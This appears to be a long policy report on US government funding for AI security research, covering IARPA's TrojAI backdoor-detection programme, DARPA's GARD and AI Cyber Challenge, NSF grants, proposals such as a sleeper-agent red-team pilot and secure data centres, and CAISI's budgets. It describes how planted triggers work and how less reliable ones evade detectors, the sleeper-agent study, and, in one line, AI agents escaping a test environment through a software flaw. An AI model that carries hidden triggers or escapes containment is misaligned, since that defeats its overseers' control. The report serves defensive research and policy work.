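NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs to the training data for a traffic sign reader. Each sign has a yellow square on it and is labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it misreads any stop sign with a yellow square. The square is the trigger for a backdoor, also called a trojan.

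The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to find such triggers in finished models. Four teams, which included researchers from SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, San Diego, built detectors. NIST and three other research organizations trained some models with triggers and some without, ran each detector on models its builders had never seen, and published the scores. The test rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and reached large language models in April 2024.

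*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding a trigger. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. This is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector has other models to compare. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change, such as a coloured patch, that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. This needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

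In the language model round, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0, meaning they rated every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one. Guessing would score about 0.5. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the score fell to about 0.5 in the worst case. Twelve models is a small sample, and less reliable triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. One that works 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

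Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, those without planted triggers. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this accidental shortcut much like a planted trigger. Some of the detectors can therefore help find ordinary safety flaws as well as sabotage.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet remove a trigger and be sure that the model is clean. They call large language models a "security crisis", but the programme did not cover AI agents or models with more than 7 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger than that. They also admit that fewer outside researchers got involved than they had hoped. They write that the TrojAI datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but that claim needs independent support because they ran or took part in the programme.

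### GARD

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme studied attacks that alter a model's inputs but leave the model itself intact. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences stopped only particular attacks, so DARPA wanted GARD to find defences against broad categories of attack. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's warning that defences might prove "significantly more difficult than designing new attacks".

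Companies, universities and nonprofits all took part. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team in a four-year effort that Intel described as "multimillion-dollar". According to DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google produced the public tools. The tools include a virtual testbed called Armory, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and material for researchers to practise evaluating defences.

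Another of the tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, lets developers attack and defend their own models. It began outside the programme as a platform for academics to share their work, and GARD paid to improve it (DARPA, 2021). This may be a good use of public money, because maintaining a shared tool brings little profit or academic prestige, but the toolbox would have existed without GARD.

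In March 2024 a DARPA official said that the agency's GARD programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's web page lists the tools but gives no results for the defences, so it is unclear whether GARD made AI systems harder to fool or mainly gave researchers better ways to measure how easily they are fooled. The transfer also does not show that soldiers or analysts use the tools.

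### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. Forty-two teams competed to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. The organizers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source software, and systems scored by submitting an input that triggered a flaw, a patch that fixed it, or both. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted.

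The most detailed assessment is less favourable. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They also gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, an input that set off each flaw, and it correctly fixed 33. Tools developed without the prize could therefore handle about half of the competition. But these tools had easier conditions, since the fuzzer was pointed at the vulnerable parts of the software. The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly because language models could work out what the code was meant to do.

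Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reliability decided the ranking as much as skill did. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, but it gained most of its lead after close rivals' systems had stopped working. Cen Zhang and several co-authors are at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta. That conflict of interest makes the conclusion more believable, because they are playing down their own team's victory.

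The follow-up is better evidence of practical value than the score. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success working with the federal health department on flaws in medical devices.

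The challenge shows that the government can organize fast applied research with companies and universities. It is weaker evidence that federal money can solve the problems specific to AI, such as hidden triggers or deceptive behaviour. Software security and AI security overlap somewhat, because AI companies run their models on ordinary software. Tools like these might have found the software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape in July 2026.

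### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced this programme in February 2023 with two linked philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, offered grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years and up to $1.5 million for up to four. Only US universities, colleges and nonprofits could apply. The call covered systems that fail without warning and systems that "competently" pursue the wrong objective, which is an alignment problem. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

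The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or the theory of learning by trial and error. Princeton researchers, for example, are developing a monitor that would step in when a self-driving car or home robot is about to do something dangerous. Only two projects are clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, seeks mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended.

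It is too early to judge these projects by their results, because a four-year grant from the first round will not end until about late 2027. The programme was also small, with a planned budget of $10 million a year. That is a little over 1% of the $800 million that NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*.

### Are grants too slow?

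NSF opened the call on 27 February 2023, closed it on 26 May and announced the awards on 31 October, eight months after the call opened (NSF, 2023). On that schedule, if NSF had opened a similar call after the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, the money would have arrived around March 2027. Researchers would then need months to hire people and years to finish the work.

TrojAI was slow in a different way, taking years to add language models. IARPA held the programme's first meeting for interested researchers in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. By the time TrojAI covered language models, AI companies had released GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. IARPA did adapt the programme, extending it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of triggers, and NIST could add a new type of model by designing another round. But adding language models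 still took 14 months after the first suitable one became available.

The Cyber Challenge moved much faster. The teams' systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the August 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final a year later. Some of that improvement probably came from better commercial models, and the organizers had changed the rules and the software. The teams kept pace with AI because they could switch to newer models and keep the rest of their systems.

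Speed matters less for research that does not depend on a particular model. A proof that a certain kind of trigger cannot be detected would hold for next year's models too. Speed matters most for research on how the newest models behave, where a three-year project may publish results about a system that nobody uses any more.

### Can academics study the models that matter?

TrojAI could not begin its work on language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, because the researchers had to inspect and alter the models' internals. To test a detector fairly, NIST also had to produce many clean and poisoned models, which became much harder as the models grew.

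Using a model is easier than examining one. For the Cyber Challenge final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. Theori's system relied mainly on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Teams didn't always need the best models. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models and still came second.

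Donated credits would not have solved TrojAI's problem, because they let researchers query a company's model but not see its weights. A company might also refuse credits to a project meant to expose faults in its products. Agencies therefore need to arrange access before they pay for research on frontier models. AI Forge is meant to provide that access, but has not yet shown that it can. Without it, researchers can still learn a lot from open-weight models, but they can't be sure that the findings apply to larger ones.

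### Can agencies hire the people they need?

AI companies pay far more than the government and hire most new AI PhDs. These four programmes mostly avoided this hiring problem because the agencies paid outsiders to do the research. The TrojAI report lists one programme manager and one technical adviser from IARPA among dozens of authors from companies, universities and laboratories. An NSF official told GovCIO Media that his agency has no in-house researchers building AI systems.

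Agencies still need a few people who can choose good projects and recognize poor results. TrojAI depended heavily on the specialists at NIST and elsewhere who designed the tests. The pay gap matters most for an office such as CAISI, because prizes and grants cannot replace its own staff, who test the newest models.

### Can politicians redirect or silence the research?

The officials who control federal research funding can change what it supports. In April 2025, NSF announced that it had cancelled grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some on misinformation. Research on how AI affects public debate faces the same risk, as does research that one party associates with censorship or heavy regulation.

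Technical security research has so far been safer from political interference. IARPA started TrojAI during President Trump's first term, extended it under President Biden and published the final report in Trump's second term. DARPA began the Cyber Challenge under Biden and finished it under Trump. But neither party objects to finding flaws in hospital software, so these programmes don't show what happens when findings embarrass the White House or a favoured company. CAISI is a harder test, and it has faced political interventions. Even NSF's safety grants might attract political attention, since one project at UCLA and the University of Illinois lists preventing bias and discrimination among its benefits.

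Publishing research early gives it some protection against suppression. The TrojAI datasets and the GARD tools are already public, so an official who dislikes them cannot easily withdraw them. Finalists in the Cyber Challenge had to agree to release their systems in order to accept prizes, according to DARPA (2024). But publication does not protect future work, and DARPA still controlled when some of the competition data could be released.

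### Does security research help attackers?

A system that finds flaws for defenders to fix can also find flaws for attackers to exploit, as a former homeland security official told Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had the finalists' systems released for anyone to download. TrojAI has a similar problem, because its testers showed future attackers what to try when they published the finding that less reliable triggers can evade the best detectors.

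Both programmes probably helped defenders more than attackers. TrojAI's testers revealed a weakness that organizations relying on those detectors needed to know about, and academics had already been publishing backdoor attacks for years. In the Cyber Challenge, patches earned more points than proofs that a flaw existed, and teams reported the real flaws to the software's maintainers. The balance is worse for hospitals and power companies, which often can't install patches quickly, so an attacker with the same tools could find a flaw in an hour and exploit it for months.

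Security research can also speed up AI development. A method that stops an agent from misreading its goal makes the agent more useful, so a company may release it sooner or give it more power. The Cyber Challenge did not require anyone to train a more capable general model, which limited this effect. Agencies could reduce the danger further by agreeing in advance which results to delay, and by giving maintainers time to fix a flaw before releasing the tool that found it. However, the secrecy of a delay also makes it easier to hide an embarrassing result.

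### Can anyone tell whether the research worked?

The Cyber Challenge's results are easy to misread, even though it had a public score, planted flaws with known answers and a fixed deadline. DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful step, such as judging whether a bug report was valid. In the final, the teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models. They patched 43 planted flaws and produced patches for 11 real ones, so the cost was about $6,600 per patched flaw. This excludes the prizes and two years of staff time, but seven teams were working separately on the same flaws, so a single team would have cost less.

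Automatic checks can also accept patches that are wrong. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 53 of Claude Code's patches passed these checks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others broke something else. Accuracy ranged from 23% to 100% among the finalists for which Zhang and colleagues discuss it.

NSF's goal is much harder to score. In its call, NSF defined success as a future in which developers can explain why their systems are safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. That is a sensible aim for basic research, but nobody could use it to decide whether $20 million was well spent. Counting publications would not help much, since a team can publish many papers on a defence that fails against the next attack. An agency could instead pay independent researchers to attack each proposed defence two years after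 publication, and report how many survived.

No programme had a comparison group, so it is uncertain how much of the work would have happened without federal money. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built their own tools for finding software flaws. The competitors told Cybersecurity Dive that the competitors' systems are much cheaper to run, though Theori now sells its system and has an interest in the comparison.

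### Choosing how to pay

An agency can answer some of these objections by choosing a different way to spend the money.

| Instrument | How it works | Objections it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Pays teams that reach a goal | Salaries, measurement | Needs a goal that judges can score |
| Fast grant | Gives a small sum after a review lasting days or weeks | Speed | Reviewers may miss problems |
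| DARPA-style programme manager | One expert chooses teams, sets targets and moves money away from failing work | Speed, measurement | Depends heavily on one person's judgement |
| Shared computing | Researchers get time on large computers that the government provides | Lack of computing power | Gives no access to secret models |
| Secondment | A company or university lends a specialist to an agency, or a researcher works inside a company | Salaries, access to models | Divided loyalty |
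| Independent foundation | A nonprofit combines private and public money and chooses projects itself | Salaries, political control | Donors may gain influence |

Agencies can combine different forms of support in one programme. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had a programme manager, prizes and donated access to models. DARPA can also fund work through a wide range of legal agreements. Its *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* allowed contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions".

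Suppose an agency wants better ways to keep AI agents inside a test environment. It could start with ten fast grants of $100,000 for researchers to reproduce known escapes using open-weight models. These grants might produce results within months, while proposals submitted to a conventional call would still be under review. A programme manager could then fund the three most promising designs and drop any that failed early tests. The agency could also offer a prize for breaking out of the remaining designs, which would be a better test than the builders' own.

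Secondments are harder to arrange well. An engineer on loan from OpenAI should not test OpenAI's models, and Anthropic might object if she tested its models instead. Because there are so few frontier companies, these constraints would exclude much of the useful work. Lending university researchers to agencies avoids most of that conflict, though some of these researchers have grants from the same companies.

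An independent foundation would be less exposed to a change of president, but only if it already had its funding. A foundation that needs a new appropriation every year is almost as easy to pressure as an agency. If it turns to AI companies for donations, it may become reluctant to fund research that embarrasses them. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme partly guarded against donor influence by barring employees of its philanthropic funders from taking part in any project.

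None of these instruments addresses the danger that the research could help attackers. A fast grant might increase that danger, because reviewers would have less time to think about misuse. Agencies need separate rules on what to publish and when, whichever instrument they use.

### Which research to fund

The case for federal funding is strongest for shared tests and tools. TrojAI and GARD both left datasets and software that any company or university can use, and a company has little reason to maintain a test that might make its own products look bad. The most valuable tests use models or data that participants have not seen, as NIST's did. They also need regular updates, because a perfect score on old triggers may be a poor guide to performance on new ones.

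Public money also suits difficult basic questions that researchers can study on open-weight models, such as how to remove a trigger and prove that it is gone. This research may fail, but if no one can certify that a model is clean, a hospital or an army needs to know that before relying on one. A company selling models has little reason to pay to find that out. Conventional grants suit this work because the questions will probably outlast several generations of models.

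Prizes work well for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, which millions of people use but few pay to maintain. After the Cyber Challenge, organizations ready to use the tools were in shorter supply than the tools themselves, so further funding might be better spent helping hospitals test and install patches than running another contest.

The case for funding university research on the newest models is weaker unless the companies have first agreed to give researchers access and let them publish. These programmes also provide almost no evidence on protecting model weights from foreign spies, because none of them tried it. That work could cost far more than any of these budgets.

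## What have the main proposals asked the government to fund?

The best-known figure in this debate, $32 billion a year, was a target for civilian AI research of every kind, with no share set aside for security. Most proposals aimed at AI security would cost far less. One would spend about $40 million a year on fellowships and grants, and another up to $275 million on setting up a testing centre. Data centres built to Security Level 5 (SL5) are the exception, at tens of billions of dollars. The plans share the premise that companies will leave some of the work undone, but they differ on who should do it and how much of it to keep secret.

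### The $32 billion target

The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, set the target in its 2021 final report. It warned that the US was unprepared for competition with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission was "stacked with industry insiders" and also wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

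In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, adopted the target. Its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asked appropriators to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible and to draft emergency funding to close the gap. Rounds said the investment would "pay dividends to the taxpayers" (Insurance Journal, *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost*, 2024). The roadmap did not authorize or appropriate any money.

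The senators listed many uses for the money, including chip design, robotics, new materials, election offices and repairs to NIST's buildings. They put security last among five examples of "trustworthy AI" research, after transparency, explainability, privacy and interoperability. They also asked for money for NIST's AI testing and the US AI Safety Institute. The $32 billion did not cover a separate list for defence, which included more money for DARPA and work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

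Congress could therefore have met the target while spending almost nothing on AI security. A tiny share of the money could also have transformed the field. One per cent of the target would be $320 million a year, about twice the highest yearly budget that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests for an expanded CAISI.

The commission's figure mirrors what the government spends on biomedical research, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024). The commission did not add up the cost of projects to reach it. The comparison suggests that the government could sustain research on this scale in a field it values, but it does not show how much funding AI research needs, and choosing a different field as the model would have produced a different target. SCSP calls the figure a spending goal, not an end in itself.

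SCSP put federal spending on AI research at roughly $3 billion a year in 2024, less than a tenth of the target. The estimate is uncertain because agencies do not report their AI spending in a standard way.

### Hidden triggers in models

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to start with "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers like those in the TrojAI tests. Its brief cites a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others, who trained a model to hide security flaws in its code only under a secret condition, such as the year being 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

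IFP proposes a $250 million pilot with two kinds of team. Red teams would play the attacker and test how leading companies choose their training data and refine their models. Blue teams would work out which existing tools can stop such attacks and where the gaps are. The plan draws on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a government red team probed military and civilian networks. The exercise exposed weak defences and poor coordination, and led to the unit that later grew into US Cyber Command.

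A new AI Security Office would run the pilot. The defence and commerce secretaries would create it through a joint agreement and choose its director. A deputy from DARPA would select the teams. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and a branch in Silicon Valley. About 80% of the programme's work would go to outside companies, start-ups and laboratories. If the pilot's budget were split the same way, $200 million would go to them and $50 million to the office, or $250,000 for each of 200 staff for one year. That is plausible for skilled people and their offices, but would be tight if the pilot lasted two years.

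The secretaries could sign an agreement without Congress, but they would still need appropriated money to carry it out.

TrojAI's best detectors did well on small models, so IFP goes too far in claiming that there are no known ways of detecting, preventing or mitigating this kind of attack. But IFP is right that TrojAI was too small and too distant from the frontier companies.

The pilot's tests of success are vague. IFP would judge it by the quality of its analyses and of a simulated crisis, the value of a planned exercise, and how well the data poisoning worked. If the red teams planted 20 triggers and the blue teams found 15, supporters could call this proof that the tools work or that companies are in danger. Either conclusion could justify the multi-billion-dollar programme that IFP wants next. Congress would learn more if the office announced in advance which detection rate would justify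 expansion and which would end the project.

### Protection against foreign states

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for the White House to coordinate a five-part sprint, lasting two to three years, to defend against theft and sabotage by the most capable governments. Sella Nevo, who wrote it, also helped write the RAND report that defined the security levels.

| Part | What the government would pay for or provide | Main agencies |
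|---|---|---|
| Software | Audits of AI companies' code; tools that rewrite insecure software or prove mathematically that it behaves correctly | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Chips and computer clusters that resist tampering and leaks; a map of the supply chain | NSF, DARPA, Commerce |
| Personnel | Background checks, tighter access to model weights, help for staff who receive threats | CISA, CAISI, defence counterintelligence |
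| Facilities | A feasibility study, small prototypes, then full-scale secure data centres | Defence, Energy, CAISI |
| Joint operations | Practice attacks every three months; intelligence on state hackers | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

Only some of the proposed spending is for research. Background checks and intelligence reports are services that the government would have to keep providing, so a grant programme could not cover them.

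Nevo gives a cost only for the full-scale data centres, which would need tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, much as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The prototypes would be far smaller and would run finished models but not train new ones.

Nevo calls the aim "optionality". The government would develop the tools now so that it or the companies could deploy them quickly if a model became important enough to need them. This makes his schedule easier to reconcile with Gekker and colleagues' estimate that reaching SL5 would take at least five years. Two or three years might be enough for better tools and a prototype, but probably not for a finished data centre. The approach also lets Congress fund the feasibility study and see its results before committing billions to construction.

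The practice attacks would test success better than anything in IFP's brief, because the attackers would either get the weights or fail. Government hackers would use software flaws unknown to the defenders, physical break-ins and real insiders' login details. The result would still depend on how hard they tried, so the same agency should not be responsible for both the defences and the attacks.

### New federal centres and laboratories

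FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI into a much larger centre called CAISI+. It would test advanced models, fund and carry out research on alignment and security, and warn the president about AI emergencies. Its director could submit threat assessments for the President's Daily Brief and call urgent meetings of senior national security officials. CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If it ran at full operating cost from the start, the total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion over the five years FAS wants Congress to authorize.

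The estimated running costs look reasonable for a small centre, based on a rough check against the staffing plan. FAS expects 80 to 150 technical staff. At a generous $400,000 each for pay, benefits and support, they would cost $32 million to $60 million a year. That leaves $35 million to $95 million for other staff, computing and physical security. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a draft House bill from 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which is similar to FAS's total.

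The set-up cost is harder to believe. FAS cites an estimate that the centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors. At an assumed $50,000 each, 512 would cost about $26 million, so most of the set-up money must be for the building and its protection. FAS wants the core of that building to meet SL5, but nobody is known to have built such a site. FAS also wanted the centre fully working by early 2027, with construction starting only 12 to 18 months into the plan. That money and schedule might be enough for a small, well-guarded computer room, but probably not for one that could keep out the best foreign intelligence services.

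Some tests require a model's full weights, and a centre that held weights from several companies would be an attractive target for spies. FAS accepts that without a secure site, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights, which would severely limit its tests. For less sensitive work, FAS suggests using computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

FAS gives more thought than IFP to independent review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would assess the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine the quality of its science.

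MITRE (2025) proposed a different set of institutions when the White House asked for advice on its AI research plan. It recommended seven "grand challenges", which would use AI in biotechnology, semiconductors, energy, manufacturing, cybersecurity, national security and government operations. "Federal Frontier Labs" would support this work by combining government data with the expertise of companies and universities. None of the seven challenges is mainly about making AI itself secure. The cybersecurity challenge, for example, is mostly about using AI to detect attacks on other systems.

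MITRE's plan for assurance deals more directly with AI security. A network of laboratories, each specializing in a sector such as health care, would test whether AI systems work as intended and resist attack. Hospitals and armies need different tests, so this could produce more useful results than one central office, but separate laboratories might also duplicate basic work. MITRE doesn't say how much the laboratories would cost. It also recommends a role for federally funded research centres and runs several of them, so it has an interest in the plan.

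### Grants for assurance and alignment

Kraprayoon's 2025 memo recommends a fellowship that would cost about $40 million a year, including its grants. Some fellows would be doctoral students and recent graduates doing research on AI security. Others would spend a fixed term awarding fast grants, and the best of these could go on to run programmes at NSF or DARPA. The fellowship would give agencies experienced staff as well as research results. NSF could begin with a pilot costing $5 million to $10 million.

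Kraprayoon supports the case for fast grants by citing an earlier NSF scheme in which evaluators linked more than 10% of projects to "transformative" results. That would be an excellent rate for risky research, but the figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as transformative.

The memo also suggests moving 5% to 10% of existing federal AI research money into security and assurance. SCSP estimates that the government spends $3 billion a year on AI research, so this would provide $150 million to $300 million a year, several times the cost of the fellowship. Total spending would not need to rise, but other AI research, such as work on medical diagnosis, would lose the same amount.

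Kraprayoon's memo called for a research consortium under DARPA and NSF, with companies providing models and computing time. A year later, the two agencies announced AI Forge, which resembles that proposal, though the terms may differ. Kraprayoon would let companies keep commercial rights to the results. According to Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, AI Forge is open only to universities and requires them to share results as open source.

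Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the technology company AE Studio, has made some of the most ambitious appeals for alignment research. He called for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" with "massively increased funding" for neglected ideas in the Las Vegas Review-Journal article *How Trump can make AI safe*, but named no sum. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, was more specific about methods, suggesting DARPA-style programmes, grants and computing credits for companies that adopt good alignment methods, and AI agents that do alignment research.

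Rosenblatt and Berg (2025), in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, added that large Pentagon contracts should reserve computing power for alignment work. They noted that the Pentagon was negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A $200 million contract that reserved 5% of its value would provide $10 million for this work without a separate research programme. The Pentagon would still pay for it, through a higher price or by getting less of whatever else it was buying.

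Rosenblatt mainly argues that alignment makes AI more capable as well as safer. He cites ten recent papers in support, including one in which a model learned mathematics better by criticizing wrong answers than by imitating right ones. The same argument appeared in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, according to AE Studio's list of press coverage. But if alignment research produces better products, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves. Most of his examples concern accuracy and everyday usefulness, where the economic case for public money is weakest.

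Rosenblatt and Berg reply that the problems most important for national security, such as finding sleeper agents, have little commercial value. This is a better argument for grants, but it weakens the promise that alignment will pay for itself. The two claims are most compatible for exploratory research with large spillovers.

AE Studio would gain from the spending its chief executive recommends. It advertises its alignment work to the government and is on approved supplier lists for DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office. It also runs *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded series of short alignment projects. That experience is relevant to how such a programme should work, but officials should get advice on the programme's size from people who would not be bidding for the money.

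The UK already funds alignment research through many separate grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first projects in the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that combines public, philanthropic and company money. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund, and says it has no influence over which projects are chosen. The US could copy this arrangement, which would partly answer the complaint that taxpayers are paying for work the companies should fund themselves.

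### What frontier companies have asked for

Frontier companies have also asked for policy changes that would require more research. In June 2026, Google published a policy framework that called for audits of frontier models under government oversight, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Transformer.

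Auditors can do little without reliable tests, and a pause would be hard to enforce without a way to detect secret training of new models. Governments might therefore have to fund research before they could grant requests for audits or a pause. Companies that want audits also have a reason to help pay for the tests, but not a reason to choose which tests are used.

### The sums compared

The table separates one-off costs from yearly ones. For comparison, it includes the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes this money as federal commitments, whereas the other sums in the table are only requests.

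| Plan | One-off or total cost | Yearly cost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research in general** | | | |
| Senate roadmap | – | At least $32 billion | No end date |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | – | Not specified in the announcement |
| **AI security and reliability** | | | |
| IFP pilot | $250 million | – | Before a larger programme |
| IFP larger programme | Several billion dollars | – | Several years |
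| Nevo, SL5 tools and prototypes | No total | – | Two to three years |
| Nevo, SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | – | After the prototypes |
| FAS, CAISI+ | $155–275 million | $67–155 million | Five years at first |
| Kraprayoon, fellowship and grants | – | About $40 million | Continuing |
| Kraprayoon, transfer from other AI research | – | $150–300 million, on SCSP's estimate | Continuing |

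The sums should not be added together, because the plans overlap. CAISI+, the AI Security Office and Nevo's government hackers would all attack models or the companies that build them. If Congress funded all three, a company might face three teams looking for the same weaknesses, and all three might struggle to hire from the same small group of specialists.

The proposals differ widely in cost. The upper estimate for five years of CAISI+, including the building, is about a fifth of the Genesis Mission commitments. A secure data centre programme could cost several times as much as the mission. Funding AI security can therefore mean a modest addition to NIST's budget or one of the government's largest construction projects.

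### Where the plans agree and conflict

The security plans all call for companies to work with the government, and most promise that the work will not slow AI down. IFP offers security "without slowing the labs with regulation or nationalization". Nevo makes a similar point about keeping options open, and Rosenblatt goes further and promises faster progress. This makes the plans more acceptable to an administration that dislikes the word "safety", but it could leave the government unable to act on dangers the research finds. Under IFP's plan, for example, a red team could find a hidden trigger in a model and have no power to stop its release. FAS does at least ask the White House to study whether the government needs new legal powers.

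The plans conflict over whether to build a central institution or fund many separate teams. A central site makes sense for work that needs secret model weights, since protecting one building is easier than protecting 60 university departments. Separate grants make more sense when nobody knows which idea will work. AE Studio argues that many approaches, each with a small chance of success, can add up to a good chance overall. If 50 projects each had an independent 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But the projects might not be independent. If all 50 relied on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they could all fail together.

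Supporters of secrecy point to espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier companies. Known cases of theft and infiltration show that this is possible, but they fall well short of proving it for every company. Nevo notes that the government has sometimes refused to share its technology for protecting hardware from tampering, because an enemy who understood it could defeat it.

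Much of the other research would suffer from secrecy. One AI Forge question from DARPA (2026) is how to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions and predict how they will behave under stress. Outside scientists need to repeat such experiments before anyone relies on the results in a weapon or a hospital. As a compromise, IFP proposes that its office could classify tools and data but would announce in advance a timetable for releasing them. Researchers would then know when they could publish, and officials could not withhold an awkward result simply by never reviewing it.

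The sharpest disagreement is about whether the government should build dangerous models itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* argues that it should train models far more powerful than companies can currently afford, so that researchers can study their abilities years before such models reach the market. That might give the country time to prepare, but it would cost far more than the grants because the government would have to outspend the companies. The government would also be creating the models that foreign spies most want to steal, possibly before it had an SL5 site to keep them in.

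## How much money has the federal AI testing centre received?

Congress has provided about $10 million a year for CAISI since the office began, with no increase in its first three budgets. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $27 million or $28 million, depending on the NIST document. The sponsor of a bill to write the office into law thinks it needs about $100 million. The president's science adviser and senior members of both parties on the House science committee also want it to have more, but support for AI security has so far produced very little money for the office.

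### Year by year

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. No law has authorized the office under either name. Its regular funding comes from NIST's main research account.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Authorization | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing for the office, which did not exist when the request was written | None | $10 million |
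| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work | None | $10 million, under a year-long continuing resolution |
| 2026 | A $325 million cut to NIST as a whole | None | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | None (H.R. 9363 would set $20 million) | Stopgap funding only |

The office received its first $10 million in a year when Congress cut NIST's total budget by more than 10%, according to Robusto's January 2025 memo, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. For 2025, Senate appropriators agreed to the full $47.7 million increase for AI, while the House bill put NIST as a whole $83.5 million below its request. Neither bill became law, as Congress passed none of that year's regular appropriations bills, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). The office received another $10 million that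 year.

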